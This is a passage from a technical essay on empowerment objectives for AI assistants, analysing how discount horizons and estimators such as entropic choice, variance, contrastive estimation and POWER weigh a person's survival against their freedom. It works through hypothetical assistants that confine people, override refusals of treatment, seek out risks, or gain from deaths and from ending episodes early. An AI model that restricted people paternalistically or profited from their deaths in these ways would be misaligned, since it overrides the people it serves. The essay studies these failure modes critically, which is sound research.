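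Most people also face dangers that an assistant can do nothing about. If a background hazard m remains whatever the assistant does, the formula for removing h still holds, with γ(1 − m) in place of γ. Suppose γ is 0.999 and a person faces two separate hazards of 0.1% each. Removing one is worth 33% of the score while the other remains. Removing the second is worth 50%, because the person can now expect to live longer. An assistant that has removed one hazard will therefore give up more of the person's remaining freedom to remove the next.

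A fixed episode length has the opposite effect. Schneider and colleagues trained with an outer discount of 0.99. With no time limit, a hazard of 1% per step would have a survival weight of 50% in the outer sum. Their episodes end after 32 steps, which reduces that weight to 13%. An agent's effective horizon can therefore be much shorter than the discount factor in a paper suggests.

The formula also assumes a constant living score, so it understates the loss from an early death if a person's options are likely to grow and overstates it if they are likely to shrink. Human mortality also changes with age, rising through most of adult life. The outer sum gives more weight to the near future, so the same hazard counts for more if it comes early.

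### A hazard as an extra discount

In the sum with the hazard, γ and 1 − h appear only as a product. If γ = 0.999 and the user faces a constant 0.1% hazard, the assistant values later moments almost exactly as it would with γ = 0.998 and no hazard. T falls from 999 to about 499. Danger therefore makes the assistant less patient about everything else, including less willing to restrict the person now to give them more options later.

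Economists have long treated mortality in this way. The standard reference is Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. In Yaari's model, a person values future consumption by its utility, multiplied by the probability of being alive to enjoy it and by a factor for impatience. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, writes the expected lifetime utility as

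∫ s(t) α(t) u(c(t)) dt

where s(t) is the probability of being alive at age t, α(t) is the discount for impatience, and u(c(t)) is the utility of consumption at that age. With empowerment in place of the utility of consumption, this is the continuous-time version of an assistant's outer sum. The total rate of discount is the mortality rate plus the rate of impatience. Someone with a 0.1% yearly risk of death who also discounts the future by 2% a year for its own sake has a total rate of 2.1%.

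Bommier objects that this model, by adding up utility over time, implicitly assumes people are neutral towards risks to their lifetime total. Such a person is indifferent between a life that mixes good and bad periods and a coin toss between a life of only good periods and one of only bad periods. Bommier proposes an alternative in which people have no built-in impatience but dislike risk to their lifetime total. They maximize the expected value of a concave function of the total, one that rises less and less steeply. Impatience then follows from the risk of death, since someone who may die young has a reason to enjoy things early.

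Bommier shows that, for a given pattern of mortality, the alternative can reproduce almost exactly the behaviour that Yaari's model predicts. The two models give very different predictions when mortality changes, which matters for a protective assistant because it decides whether to lower a person's risk of death. An assistant that applied a concave function to the discounted total would give up a larger fraction of the score than hT/(1 + hT) to remove a hazard completely, because it would also value the certainty. The formula therefore follows from adding up scores and taking the average, and making the assistant averse to risk would make it more protective.

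*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses the same mathematics to train simulated bodies to stay within limits on things like joint torque. When an action breaks a limit, the method lowers a "continuation probability", α, and multiplies both the reward and the discount factor by it. The agent loses some of its current and future reward, as if it might have died, although the simulation can continue.

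They prove that adding a constant to the reward at every step has the same effect as rewarding the agent for survival. This survival reward equals the constant times the probability of lasting until a random stopping time. In their walking experiments, the reward is 1 minus the effort used. If an episode could never end early, the 1 would make no difference to what the agent learned. With a continuation probability, the 1 gives the agent a reason to stay within the limits, and in these experiments they did not have to tune a further penalty.

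Empowerment has a similar built-in reward for survival, because almost every living person scores above zero. The general level of these scores determines how much the assistant loses if the person dies. It does not affect the assistant's choice between two equally safe states, which depends only on the difference between their scores.

### From time steps to years

The size of the score has a large effect at the scale of a human life. If one step is a year and T is 50 years, γ is about 0.98. An annual death risk of 1 in 1,000 then gives hT = 0.05, and removing that risk is worth 0.05/1.05, or 4.8% of the bits.

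A person with 20 bits of empowerment has about a million distinguishable futures, and 4.8% of 20 bits is 0.95 bits. To remove a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the assistant would cut those futures to about 542,000, a loss of nearly half. For a person with 4 bits, the same share would be only about an eighth of their futures. To remove a risk of 1 in 100 a year, the assistant would give up a third of the bits, which for the person with 20 bits is about 99% of their futures.

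These figures depend on 20 bits being the right description of a person's life, and nobody has measured such a number. A million futures could include many that differ only in ways the person would not care about. The figures also depend on the risk and the score staying the same for decades, and on the restriction removing the risk completely.

The length of a step does not affect the result of the outer-sum formula as long as the designer adjusts γ to match. Dividing each year into days makes the hazard per step about 365 times smaller and T about 365 times larger, so hT does not change. If γ stays the same, changing the step length changes the result. With steps of a tenth of a second, a γ of 0.99 gives a T of about ten seconds, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year amounts to about 3 in 10 billion over that time. A robot with these settings might pull someone out of the path of a car, but it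 would have practically no reason to interfere with their smoking. To plan over 50 years in steps that short, it would need a γ within one part in ten billion of 1.

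## How the choice of estimator changes the price of death

Empowerment is slow to compute exactly because it requires a search over every way of choosing the actions. Du and colleagues judged the existing methods too slow for an assistant that learns alongside a person. Assistants therefore use faster formulas, most of which match empowerment only when each action has just one possible result. These formulas are most likely to be wrong about accidental deaths, because those happen by chance.

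The earlier example of a person who can go to any of 16 places in one step can be used to test all the estimators. The person picks each place with equal probability, and a 1% chance of dying on the way lowers exact empowerment from 4 bits to 3.96. The figures that follow are original calculations unless a source is named.

### Counting the states within reach

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) propose three measures of how much "choice" another agent has. They wanted an assistant that could learn by watching, but computing someone's empowerment requires a simulator and a list of the actions open to that person. They expected that the drive to keep many states within reach would include self-preservation.

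The simplest of the three, discrete choice, is the number of states that the agent has any chance of occupying after n steps:

DC = number of states s with P(Sₙ = s) > 0

This count ignores how likely each state is. The person in the example can reach 16 living places whether the risk of death is 1% or 99%. If the count includes the dead state, as the formula implies, the risk raises it to 17, or to 32 if the state also records where the body lies. Danger lowers the count only when death is certain. The count is then 1, because a dead agent still occupies one state, and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

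Du and colleagues used a sampled version of empowerment in a small grid world. They simulated 1,000 random futures and took the logarithm of the number of different end states. The probability of death slightly affects this score, because a future that ends in death uses up a sample that might have reached a new place. If there are 1,000 equally likely places, 1,000 samples reach about 632 of them. With a 1% risk of death, they produce about 630 different outcomes, including death. The score falls by 0.07%, about a fifteenth of the drop in exact empowerment.

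### Measuring how unpredictable the future is

Entropic choice replaces the count with the entropy of the future state:

EC = H(Sₙ)

Empowerment subtracts a second term, H(Sₙ | A), the uncertainty that remains when the actions are known. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that entropic choice and empowerment are equal in a deterministic world if empowerment is computed under the agent's own policy. When outcomes are partly random, entropic choice counts the randomness as if the agent had caused it.

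With M equally likely places and a probability h of death, the score is

EC = H(h) + (1 − h) · log₂ M

where H(h) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the person dies. In the example, the 1% risk raises the score from 4 bits to 4.04. The score peaks when death is as likely as each of the living outcomes, at h = 1/(M + 1). For 16 places, that is a 5.9% chance of death. An assistant that compared only these scores would prefer any risk up to about 15.6% to complete safety.

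The effect is worse for people with few options. Someone who can go to only two places has the highest entropic choice when their chance of dying is one in three, and they score higher with a 77% chance of death than with none.

Franzmeyer and colleagues corrected for one kind of spurious variety. Their assistant measures the entropy given its own actions, so it can't raise the score by behaving erratically, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether to trip the person up. It could still raise the score by leading the person onto thin ice, which may or may not break.

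Their third measure, immediate choice, looks only one step ahead and assumes that no two actions lead to the same state. It is then enough to know how unpredictable the person's next action is:

IC = H(π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. The formula does not include the action's outcome, so it does not account for accidental death. After death, all actions lead to the same state, a case the formula's assumptions rule out. If a simulated person's policy still assigned equal probabilities to five moves after death, the formula would return 2.32 bits.

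Immediate choice can still drop near dangers that people know about. A walker who sees a cliff edge and rules out one of five moves scores 2 bits instead of 2.32, so the assistant has a reason to steer them elsewhere. A walker who hasn't noticed the edge still scores the full 2.32 bits, so the assistant would protect careful people better than careless ones.

Franzmeyer and colleagues compared the three measures on a small grid. All three gave similar maps, with high scores in open areas and the lowest score in a dead end. The agent was alone and nothing on the grid could kill it, so the comparison supports using the measures to map open space but provides no evidence about how they treat danger.

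### The variance of final positions

Counting states makes little sense when positions vary continuously, so for their study with human pilots, Du and colleagues simulated 10 random futures from each state and used the variance of the final positions as the score. Variance can stand in for empowerment if random noise blurs all outcomes equally, because a wider spread then means an observer can tell more outcomes apart. Du and colleagues state that the measure assumes uniform noise that is weak compared with the effect of the actions. They warn that it is sensitive to noise that differs between states, which is the kind of noise a local danger introduces.

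Suppose that the person survives with probability p. The final positions of survivors have variance σ², and everyone who dies ends up at one spot, at a distance d from the survivors' average position. The total variance is

pσ² + p(1 − p)d²

The first term measures the spread among survivors and shrinks as the risk grows. The second depends on d, the gap between the living and the dead. If people die near the middle of the area they could have reached, d is close to zero and a 1% risk lowers the score by 1%, as it does with exact empowerment. The risk raises the score if d is greater than σ/√p, which is about one standard deviation for small risks.

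If a fall from a cliff would leave the body five standard deviations away, a 1% risk of falling raises the score by 24%. The score is highest when the chance of death is 48%, at almost seven times the score for complete safety. With only 10 simulated futures, a 1% risk does not show up about 90% of the time, so the assistant would usually see no danger and occasionally see a large bonus.

Restricting a person's options also lowers variance proportionally more than it lowers empowerment, because variance is not logarithmic. If the 16 places lie in a row and an assistant closes off eight of them at one end, the person loses a quarter of their bits but three quarters of the variance. Even when the place of death adds nothing to the spread, an assistant comparing single scores would close off the eight places only if the risk of death were above 75%, compared with 25% under exact empowerment.

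Du and colleagues checked their measure against the known empowerment of a pendulum. Both peak when the pendulum balances upright. The check did not involve death, since a pendulum can always keep moving.

### How much a sum over time repairs

Du et al. and Franzmeyer et al. both train the assistant on a discounted sum of scores. Entropy, variance and the logarithm of the count are all zero after death, so the sum penalizes death even if the individual scores reward danger. In the table, the person with 16 places faces a 1% risk of death at every step. A negative survival weight means the assistant prefers the danger to safety. For the variance, the places lie in a row and the place of death is five standard deviations away.

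| Score | Weight at γ = 0 | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Fewest safe places preferred to the danger at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact empowerment | 1% | 9% | 50% | 4 |
| Logarithm of the count | −2% | 6% | 49% | 5 |
| Entropic choice | −1% | 7% | 49% | 5 |
| Variance | −24% | −14% | 38% | 13 |

At γ = 0.99, most of the penalty for death comes from the later scores the person loses, and the first three formulas nearly agree. At γ = 0, all three substitutes favour danger. A designer who lowers γ to make an assistant less protective could therefore end up with one that seeks out risks, which would not happen with exact empowerment.

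Franzmeyer and colleagues define discrete choice as a count of options rather than its logarithm, so halving a person's options halves the score. At γ = 0.99, an assistant that added up these counts would leave the person at least 10 of the 16 places, twice as many as one that used the logarithm would leave.

### The contrastive estimator

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* estimates effective empowerment by training neural networks to match present situations with the futures that followed them. The method doesn't need a simulator or a formula for how the world works.

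As the assistant and the person act, the assistant records each state s, the person's action a, its own action b, and a future state g from a random number of steps later. One network turns s, a and b into a list of numbers, or vector. A second network does the same for s and b alone, and a third for g. Multiplying either of the first two vectors by the third, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives a score for how well that present and future fit together.

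The networks then train on batches of recorded pairs. For each present, they learn to give the future that really followed a higher score than the other futures in the batch. They also learn the reverse task of finding the right present for each future. After ideal training, the two kinds of score are

with the person's action: log [P(g | s, a, b) / P(g)] − log C₁

without it: log [P(g | s, b) / P(g)] − log C₂

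C₁ and C₂ are unknown constants. Subtracting the second score from the first gives the assistant's reward:

log [P(g | s, a, b) / P(g | s, b)] + c, where c = log(C₂/C₁)

The first part measures how much more likely the person's action made the future that occurred. Its average is the mutual information between the action and the future.

If c is zero, this estimator matches exact empowerment in the example. When the person survives, their action made the place they reached 16 times as likely as it would otherwise have been, so the reward is 4 bits. When they die, the action made no difference, so the reward is 0. The average is 3.96 bits.

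That result holds only if the recorded futures include death. If the recording stops when the person dies, and the program draws futures only from within the recording, the networks never receive a dead state and the score is 4 bits whatever the risk of death.

### A constant that pays for staying alive

Training can't determine the constant c, because it only compares scores within a batch, and adding the same number to every score leaves those comparisons unchanged. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* says that c does not affect which behaviour is best. This is correct if every course of action lasts equally long, since c then adds the same total to each.

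It stops being correct if death ends the episode and the program pays nothing afterward. The assistant then collects c only while the person is alive. Suppose that the person's true score is E at every step, the hazard is h, and T = γ/(1 − γ), as before. Leaving out the danger within each look-ahead, the survival weight becomes

(1 + c/E) · hT/(1 + hT)

At γ = 0.9, the paper's standard outer discount, a 1% hazard has a survival weight of 8.3% when the constant c is zero. If E is 1 bit, setting c to +1 bit doubles the weight to 16.5%, and setting it to −0.5 bits halves it to 4.1%. At −1 bit, the assistant is indifferent to whether the person lives. Below that, each step of the person's life lowers the total, so the assistant gains by ending the episode early.

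In a small-grid training example from the paper, the estimate soon turned positive and stayed positive. A positive estimate rules out an incentive to end the episode early, at least in that example, but it does not show how much of the estimate is influence and how much is the constant.

Researchers have observed the same effect in imitation learning, where an agent learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. In one common method, a discriminator network estimates the probability D that a piece of behaviour came from the expert, and the agent's reward increases with D. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that common implementations give zero reward after an episode ends. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode. The alternative, log D, is always negative, so the agent gains by ending the episode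 quickly, even by failing.

They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They used an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every input, so the reward was the same positive number at every step and contained no information about the task. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright kept the reward coming. This is strong evidence that a constant reward alone can shape behaviour when episodes can end early.

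A positive constant is harmful when a task should end. Kostrikov and colleagues describe an agent that can either go straight to a goal or first take a step back and repeat its approach. At γ = 0.99, the detour yields a higher return unless the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the last. In an experiment with a simulated robot arm, an agent with the positive reward failed completely to imitate 600 demonstrations of a task that it had to finish quickly. An assistant with a large positive c could likewise delay a person from reaching a goal that ends the episode.

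*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias, and traces both to the implicit zero after the end. Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to add an explicit absorbing state and learn a reward for it. The return from the last real step is then

r(last step) + γr(end) + γ²r(end) + …

where r(end) is the learned reward for the absorbing state. According to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), this turns a task of limited length into an endless one and requires changes to each simulated environment.

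An empowerment assistant can likewise be fixed by continuing to apply the estimator after death. A dead person has no influence, so an estimator that is accurate except for an added constant c returns 0 + c. The assistant then collects c at every step whether the person is alive or dead, so the constant doesn't affect its choices.

*Addressing reward bias* objects that Kostrikov and colleagues' method does not handle tasks where only some of the possible endings count as success. This objection matters less for empowerment, because empowerment already gives a finished task and a fatal accident the same score if both end in a state the agent cannot leave.

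Restarting the simulation after a death creates a different problem. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes that the person can reach every state, and notes that this holds automatically if the world resets to a starting state chosen at random from all states. But if the sum of scores continues through the reset, death only moves the person to a new starting position, and the assistant could even gain if the person was in a cramped corner.

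### POWER and the reward that death keeps

Some researchers replace empowerment with measures based on goals. The full formula for POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues prefer, is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent could collect from state s under one reward function R, and the average is over many reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward.

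If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can settle in any of M places has a POWER of M/(M + 1), the expected value of the best of M random numbers. For 16 places that is 0.94, while a dead agent still has a POWER of 0.5. Death therefore reduces the agent's POWER by 47%, and a 1% risk of death reduces it by 0.47%, about half the percentage by which the same risk reduces empowerment.

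POWER penalizes death less than empowerment does, but it can still favor more confinement to protect the person because it penalizes lost options even less. Halving the places from 16 to eight lowers POWER by only 5.6%, compared with 25% for empowerment, because the best of eight random numbers is nearly as good as the best of 16. An assistant that maximized the person's POWER would close off half of the places to avoid a one-time risk of death above 12%, while one that maximized empowerment would do so only for a risk above 25%.

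The threshold also depends on how a program treats death. If the program stops at death and counts everything afterward as zero, the dead person also loses the 0.5, and the threshold drops from 12% to 5.6%. If the random rewards instead run from −1 to 0, a living person with 16 places has a POWER of −0.06, so a program that counts death as zero would rank death above life.

Turner and colleagues also consider agents that do not act optimally. They note that a person could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say the person has the power to win. They therefore define a version of POWER that uses the policy an agent would actually follow for each reward function. In their example, an agent could settle in any of five final states, with rewards between 0 and 1. Its POWER is 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five states, 3/4 if it knows how to reach only three, and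 1/2 if it acts at random.

A dead agent also has a POWER of one half. This version would account for a toddler's inability to avoid a swimming pool, which channel capacity ignores. But if the toddler's behaviour were completely random, their death would not reduce their POWER. The measure rewards the assistant for protecting a person only to the extent that the person can pursue goals.

### A measure that protects the last options

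Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, make reliability part of the score. For every goal g that a person might have, the robot estimates V(g), the probability that the person would achieve it, allowing for habits and mistakes. It then computes

X = sum of V(g)² over all goals

W = log₂ X

W is the person's power in bits. Squaring the probabilities penalizes unreliability. A choice between two certain outcomes gives an X of 2, whereas a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results between them, gives an X of 1.

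Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single decision by a fully rational person, W is at least as large as mutual information minus the remaining uncertainty H(S | A), whatever rule the person uses to choose actions. Entropic choice adds that uncertainty to mutual information, and empowerment leaves it out. For the person with 16 places and a 1% risk of death, entropic choice is 4.04 bits, W is 3.97 bits, empowerment is 3.96 bits and the lower bound on W is 3.88 bits. A small risk therefore directly lowers W slightly less than it lowers empowerment, despite the squaring.

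The strong protection comes from the next step. The robot does not add up W over time. With the settings that Heitzig and Potham chose, its reward at each moment, if there is one person, is

U = −X^(−1.1)

This number is always negative and approaches zero as the person's options grow. Its shape is meant to discourage the robot from offsetting a severe loss of power with gains elsewhere. With several people, the robot would not take away one person's last choice between two options, however much this increased the power of someone else who already had at least that much choice.

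The result for death depends on which goals the designer includes. If the goals concern only what happens to the person, a dead person fulfils exactly one of them, so X is 1 and the reward is −1. Heitzig and Potham use the same X for a permanent coma. The table below gives the losses for a person who starts with 1,024 certain options.

| What is left | Loss of empowerment | Loss of the robot's reward U |
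|---|---|---|
| 512 options | 1 bit | 0.0006 |
| 16 options | 6 bits | 0.047 |
| 2 options | 9 bits | 0.47 |
| 1 option, or death | 10 bits | 1.00 |

For an agent that starts with 1,024 options, death lowers the objective 21 times as much as losing all but 16 of them. Going from two options to one lowers it more than going from 1,024 to two. In bits of empowerment, death is only 1.7 times as large a loss as being left with 16 options.

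These numbers imply strict protection of people who have many options. Suppose a patient robot can remove a one-time 1% risk of death by permanently restricting a person who has 1,024 options. If it maximized empowerment, it would leave them at least 956. With Heitzig and Potham's reward, it would leave as few as 64, because that reward puts a high value on a person's last few options and very little on the rest.

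Heitzig and Potham consider a related case in which a robot decides whether to give someone access to a pill that causes a permanent coma. The pill adds an option, but the person might take it. With 100 other options, an outer discount of 0.99 and an exponent of −1 instead of −1.1, they find that a robot using the newer measure provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it in any time step is below about one in a million. An assistant that added up potential empowerment would accept a chance of about 22 in a million.

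Because of the preference for reliability, W can also be negative for someone who has almost no control over an uncertain future. If a coin toss decides which of two things happens to a prisoner, and the prisoner can't influence it, X is 0.5 and the robot's reward is −2.1. Death gives −1 because its outcome is certain. The robot would therefore prefer the prisoner's death to a life decided by chance. A designer could avoid this ranking by including goals about the wider world, because a dead person can't influence those either and their W would also fall below zero.

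## Do short horizons curb protection, and what do they give up?

Shortening the horizon seems like a simple way to curb overprotection. The argument is that protecting someone takes away options now, while a death lowers the score only if it falls within the horizon. With a shorter horizon, an assistant would gain less from protecting people and lose just as much, so it would protect them less.

Both claims hold for some dangers but not others. Numbers without a named source are original calculations. They assume that an unrestricted person would score the same every day while alive.

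### Which deaths a short horizon leaves out

A single moment of danger has the same weight under any single horizon that includes it, so shortening the horizon does little to curb protection against immediate dangers, such as a car that might hit someone in the next second.

The argument that short horizons curb protection fits slow dangers better. Suppose an illness has a 20% chance of killing someone on day 90. An assistant that compares single scores and looks ten days ahead gives the illness no weight until day 80. From then on, it would give up as much as 20% of the person's score to prevent the death, but it would be too late for a month-long treatment.

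If an assistant instead adds up scores computed afresh each day, a death on day 90 removes every score from then on, even if each score has a look-ahead of only one day. At an outer discount of 0.993 per day, those scores make up 53% of the total. The illness has little weight only if the designer shortens both the look-ahead and the outer sum.

### When the cost of protection comes later

Protection does not always reduce current options. A medicine without side effects removes a danger and restricts nobody. Any horizon long enough to include the death that the medicine would prevent favours giving it, but a shorter horizon provides no reason to do so.

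In other cases the cost comes later than the danger, and a short horizon makes the assistant more protective. Suppose a person has a 1% risk of dying tomorrow. A drug would remove the risk but permanently damage their eyesight from day 31 on. If the damage takes away a share r of their bits, the assistant gives the drug whenever

r < 0.01/γ³⁰

At a daily discount of 0.9, the assistant would accept damage that removes up to 24% of the person's bits in order to protect them. The limit is 1.4% at 0.99 and 1.0% at 0.999. The assistant accepts much more damage at 0.9 because it gives almost no weight to the years of poor eyesight.

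A short horizon therefore reliably curbs only protection that imposes a lasting restriction now to remove a danger spread over a long time. This kind is important because it includes keeping people at home for their own safety. But a short horizon also affects restrictions that most people would want.

### A treatment that pays off later

Suppose that a treatment for the illness halves the person's bits for 30 days, starting today, and completely removes the 20% risk of death on day 90. If a normal day's score counts as 1, the treatment costs

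½(1 + γ + … + γ²⁹) = ½(1 − γ³⁰)/(1 − γ)

and it gains

0.2(γ⁹⁰ + γ⁹¹ + …) = 0.2γ⁹⁰/(1 − γ)

The gain exceeds the loss only if γ is above about 0.9925. At 0.99, the assistant refuses the treatment because it counts a loss of 13.0 days' worth of score and a gain of 8.1. At 0.993, it accepts because it counts a loss of 13.6 days and a gain of 15.2.

The assistant that accepts at a discount factor of 0.993 is not generally overprotective. By the formula hT/(1 + hT), it would permanently give up only about 1.4% of the person's bits to remove a daily hazard of 1 in 10,000, or a 3.6% risk of death per year. A middle setting can therefore justify a month of illness to avoid a large risk, while still ruling out lifelong confinement when the risk is small.

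The same setting justifies brief restraint much more readily. At a discount factor of 0.993, any one-off risk of death tomorrow above 0.7% would justify taking away all of a person's options today. So whether 0.993 is moderate depends on how long the restriction lasts.

The right middle setting also depends on when the danger comes. If the same 20% risk lay further off, the assistant would need more patience to accept the treatment, and the extra patience would make it more willing to restrict the person permanently:

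| Day of the danger | Lowest discount that accepts the treatment | Share of bits given up for good to remove a daily hazard of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9925 | 1.3% |
| 365 | 0.9963 | 2.6% |
| 3,650 | 0.9992 | 11% |

If a designer wants the assistant to take seriously an illness ten years away, they have to accept about eight times as much weight on small continuing hazards as they would if they cared only about the next three months.

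### The case for a long horizon

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues for long horizons instead. People with very different final goals need many of the same things to reach them, such as health, knowledge, wealth and allies. The further ahead they plan, the more their best plans have in common, and Cannell expects the plans for nearly all reasonable goals to converge on the one that maximizes empowerment. An AI could then serve people's long-term interests just by empowering them, without a detailed model of their values.

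On this view, the objective works partly because it gives an agent a strong drive to keep people alive. Cannell writes that an agent about to die has almost no empowerment. Cannell also points to Franzmeyer and colleagues' assistant, which blocked the path of the agent it was helping when its planning horizon was short and moved out of the way when it was longer.

Cannell thinks experiments already show convergence that is fairly fast relative to a human lifespan. Those experiments used simulated worlds with a handful of possible goals, so they are weak evidence about real people's plans. Someone who wants to write one book and someone who wants to live to 100 may both benefit from good health, but they could reasonably disagree about a treatment that would keep them from working for a year.

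In reply to a critic, Cannell suggested that a designer could match the assistant's discount rate to the person's, so that the assistant would sometimes give up long-term options for short-term ones. But too much discounting would undo the convergence, so Cannell preferred to keep the horizon long and have the assistant learn people's short-term values separately.

Matching the assistant's discount to the person's would not lead to a setting like 0.993 per day, because at that rate a score one year away counts for only 8% of today's, and few people care so little about next year. Someone who discounts the future by 2% a year has a daily discount of about 0.99994. An assistant with that discount would accept the treatment, but it would also give up 64% of the person's bits to remove a daily hazard of 1 in 10,000. An assistant exactly as patient as the person can therefore protect them far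 more than they would choose, because its score treats death as a total loss and counts lost freedom only in bits.

### Fences, mistakes and savings

In an online exchange, a critic told Cannell that people often accept less empowerment for more safety. They fence off stairs to prevent falls, restrict the sale of dangerous drugs, and design electrical sockets without exposed live wires. Cannell answered that these restrictions are empowering, because death and disability take away far more options than a fence does, and someone who commits in advance to avoiding an addictive drug may keep more options than someone who doesn't.

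The critic replied that this works only if the AI has a model of human irrationality. A perfectly rational person would not make the simple mistakes that a fence prevents, so an AI that assumed rationality would assign no value to one. The critic thought that modelling irrationality was an ill-posed problem that contained most of the difficulty of aligning AI. Cannell disagreed, giving the example of a child who doesn't understand what the fence is for. Cannell argued that the AI should compute the child's empowerment with its own, more accurate model of the world, which would show that the fence prevents death or injury.

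Cannell's answer solves only part of the problem. With an accurate model of the world, the AI could predict what happens if the child steps off the landing. But it would still calculate potential empowerment as if the child could always choose to step back, as it did for the toddler beside the swimming pool, so the fence would count as removing an option. To account for the fence's benefit, the AI has to predict how likely the child is to fall. The critic was right that this requires a model of the child's mistakes, although a rough estimate of how often children fall might be enough here.

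Even with a good estimate, the horizon matters. Suppose a staircase is so dangerous that a child has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal fall every day. A gate at the top would prevent this but reduce the places the child can go from 17 to 16, which reduces their empowerment, measured in bits, by 2.1%. The assistant would install a permanent gate only at a discount above about 0.9954. At 0.993, it would accept the month-long treatment but leave the stairs open. Cannell's defence of the fence therefore depends on a long horizon.

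Charlie Steiner raised a different problem with long horizons in a comment on the essay. Steiner argued that an AI trying to empower people would want them to accumulate resources but never spend them, and might even try to persuade them to want power for its own sake. Cannell agreed that long-term planning favours saving, but argued that much apparent spending is an exchange, as when money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence. Cannell conceded that some spending, such as on an expensive meal eaten alone, brings only immediate pleasure.

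The outer sum makes this problem worse because waiting never brings a better time to spend. With a constant discount, the assistant looks equally far ahead every day, so the reasons for saving stay just as strong. The same is true of physical risk. A climber might stay healthy for 40 years in order to climb a dangerous mountain, but the assistant would have as much reason to object at the end as at the beginning, unless the climber's remaining life had become short.

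People also give up options when they have children. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has fewer holiday destinations to choose from after having a child, and warns that an assistant should not hinder that decision. Cannell accepts that an AI that empowered only a narrow group of people might try to end reproduction, but thinks one that empowered humanity broadly would be less likely to.

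The objective also doesn't account for a person's reasons for refusing treatment, since death scores zero whatever they want. Cannell defended this too, arguing that a wish to die usually comes from suffering and that most people would prefer relief if they could have it. Another commenter replied that several countries allow euthanasia and that it is sometimes the moral choice. A shorter horizon would make an assistant less likely to override such a refusal, but only by making it give less weight to everyone's later life.

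### A theorem about very long horizons

Cannell's claim of convergence is informal. The closest formal result is the theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that links effective empowerment to reward:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

E is the discounted sum of the person's scores. J is the reward the person collects, averaged over all the goals they might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better of two actions, with zero meaning that they choose at random, and e is about 2.718. Rearranged, the theorem puts a floor under the person's reward:

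J ≥ (e/β) · √E

If an assistant raises E, it raises this floor. The floor is lower for people who choose well. With the same empowerment, it is a tenth as high at β = 100 as at β = 10.

The theorem covers only "sufficiently large" values of γ, and the paper does not give a threshold. Its main experiments use an outer discount of 0.9, which may or may not be large enough.

The proof takes the limit as γ approaches 1, where the look-ahead becomes extremely long. If people can always get from any state to any other, their state in the distant future depends on their habits, which depend on their goals, and not on where they are now or what they do next. An action now can therefore carry information about the distant future only by revealing the person's goal. The proof shows that an action can reveal little about the goal unless the person's choices earn them more reward than random choices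 would.

This reasoning fails if the person can die. The assumption as written requires only that the person can reach every state from the starting state, which can be true of someone who starts out alive. But the proof works only if the distant future is independent of the present, which isn't the case when an action now could kill the person permanently.

Suppose a person chooses once between two buttons, one that leaves them in a room forever and one that kills them. The theorem's goals cover all states evenly, including death, so on average the person is equally likely to press either button. Their choice determines the distant future, and √E approaches 0.83 in the proof's natural-logarithm units. With β = 1, the right side of the theorem can't exceed 1/e, or 0.37, so the inequality is false in this world however close γ is to 1. Any other irreversible choice would cause the same failure.

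If instead nobody can avoid the danger, the person is dead in the distant future whatever they do, so that future is independent of the present. The inequality can hold, but all the scores and their sum shrink towards zero as γ approaches 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the person's reward is not negative, which is already part of the definition.

The floor can shrink toward zero even if nobody dies. In one example, a person can move freely between two rooms at every step, likes both equally, and so picks one at random. A longer look-ahead makes each choice matter less, because later choices overwrite it. The discounted sum of the person's effective empowerment falls from 0.059 bits at γ = 0.9 to 0.0071 bits at 0.99 and 0.0007 bits at 0.999. If E instead averages over people with different goals, it need not shrink toward zero, but what remains measures how much an action reveals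 about a person's goal rather than how much the action changes.

The last step of the proof, which moves from the limit back to "sufficiently large" values of γ, also has a gap. Two quantities can have the same limit even if the one that should be smaller is larger at every value of γ before the limit. The step needs one limit to be strictly smaller than the other, and the proof does not establish this.

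The theorem is therefore a poor reason to give a very long horizon to an assistant that serves mortal people. As γ approaches 1, the guarantee fails or becomes empty, while the weight on survival approaches 100% for any continuing hazard. The idea that options help people with many different goals may still be right, but this proof does not cover choices between freedom and survival.

### Scoring only the futures in which the person lives

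A designer could leave the horizon long and change how the objective treats death. One way is to average the scores only over futures in which the person is still alive:

I(A; S | alive)

This gives survival no weight. A person with 16 places to go scores 4 bits whether their risk of death is 1% or 30%, so the assistant never locks doors to keep them safe. It also refuses the treatment at every discount, because the treatment takes away at most 15 days' worth of options and the 20% of futures in which the person dies do not count.

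The objective rewards some deaths when some people end up with fewer options than others, because it averages only over the living. Suppose an operation leaves half of all patients with 8 bits of empowerment and the other half with 1 bit, for an average of 4.5 bits. The assistant would prefer an operation that left the first half with 8 bits and killed the rest, since the average among the living would then be 8 bits. A short horizon gives too little weight to some deaths, but with exact empowerment it never rewards the assistant for them.

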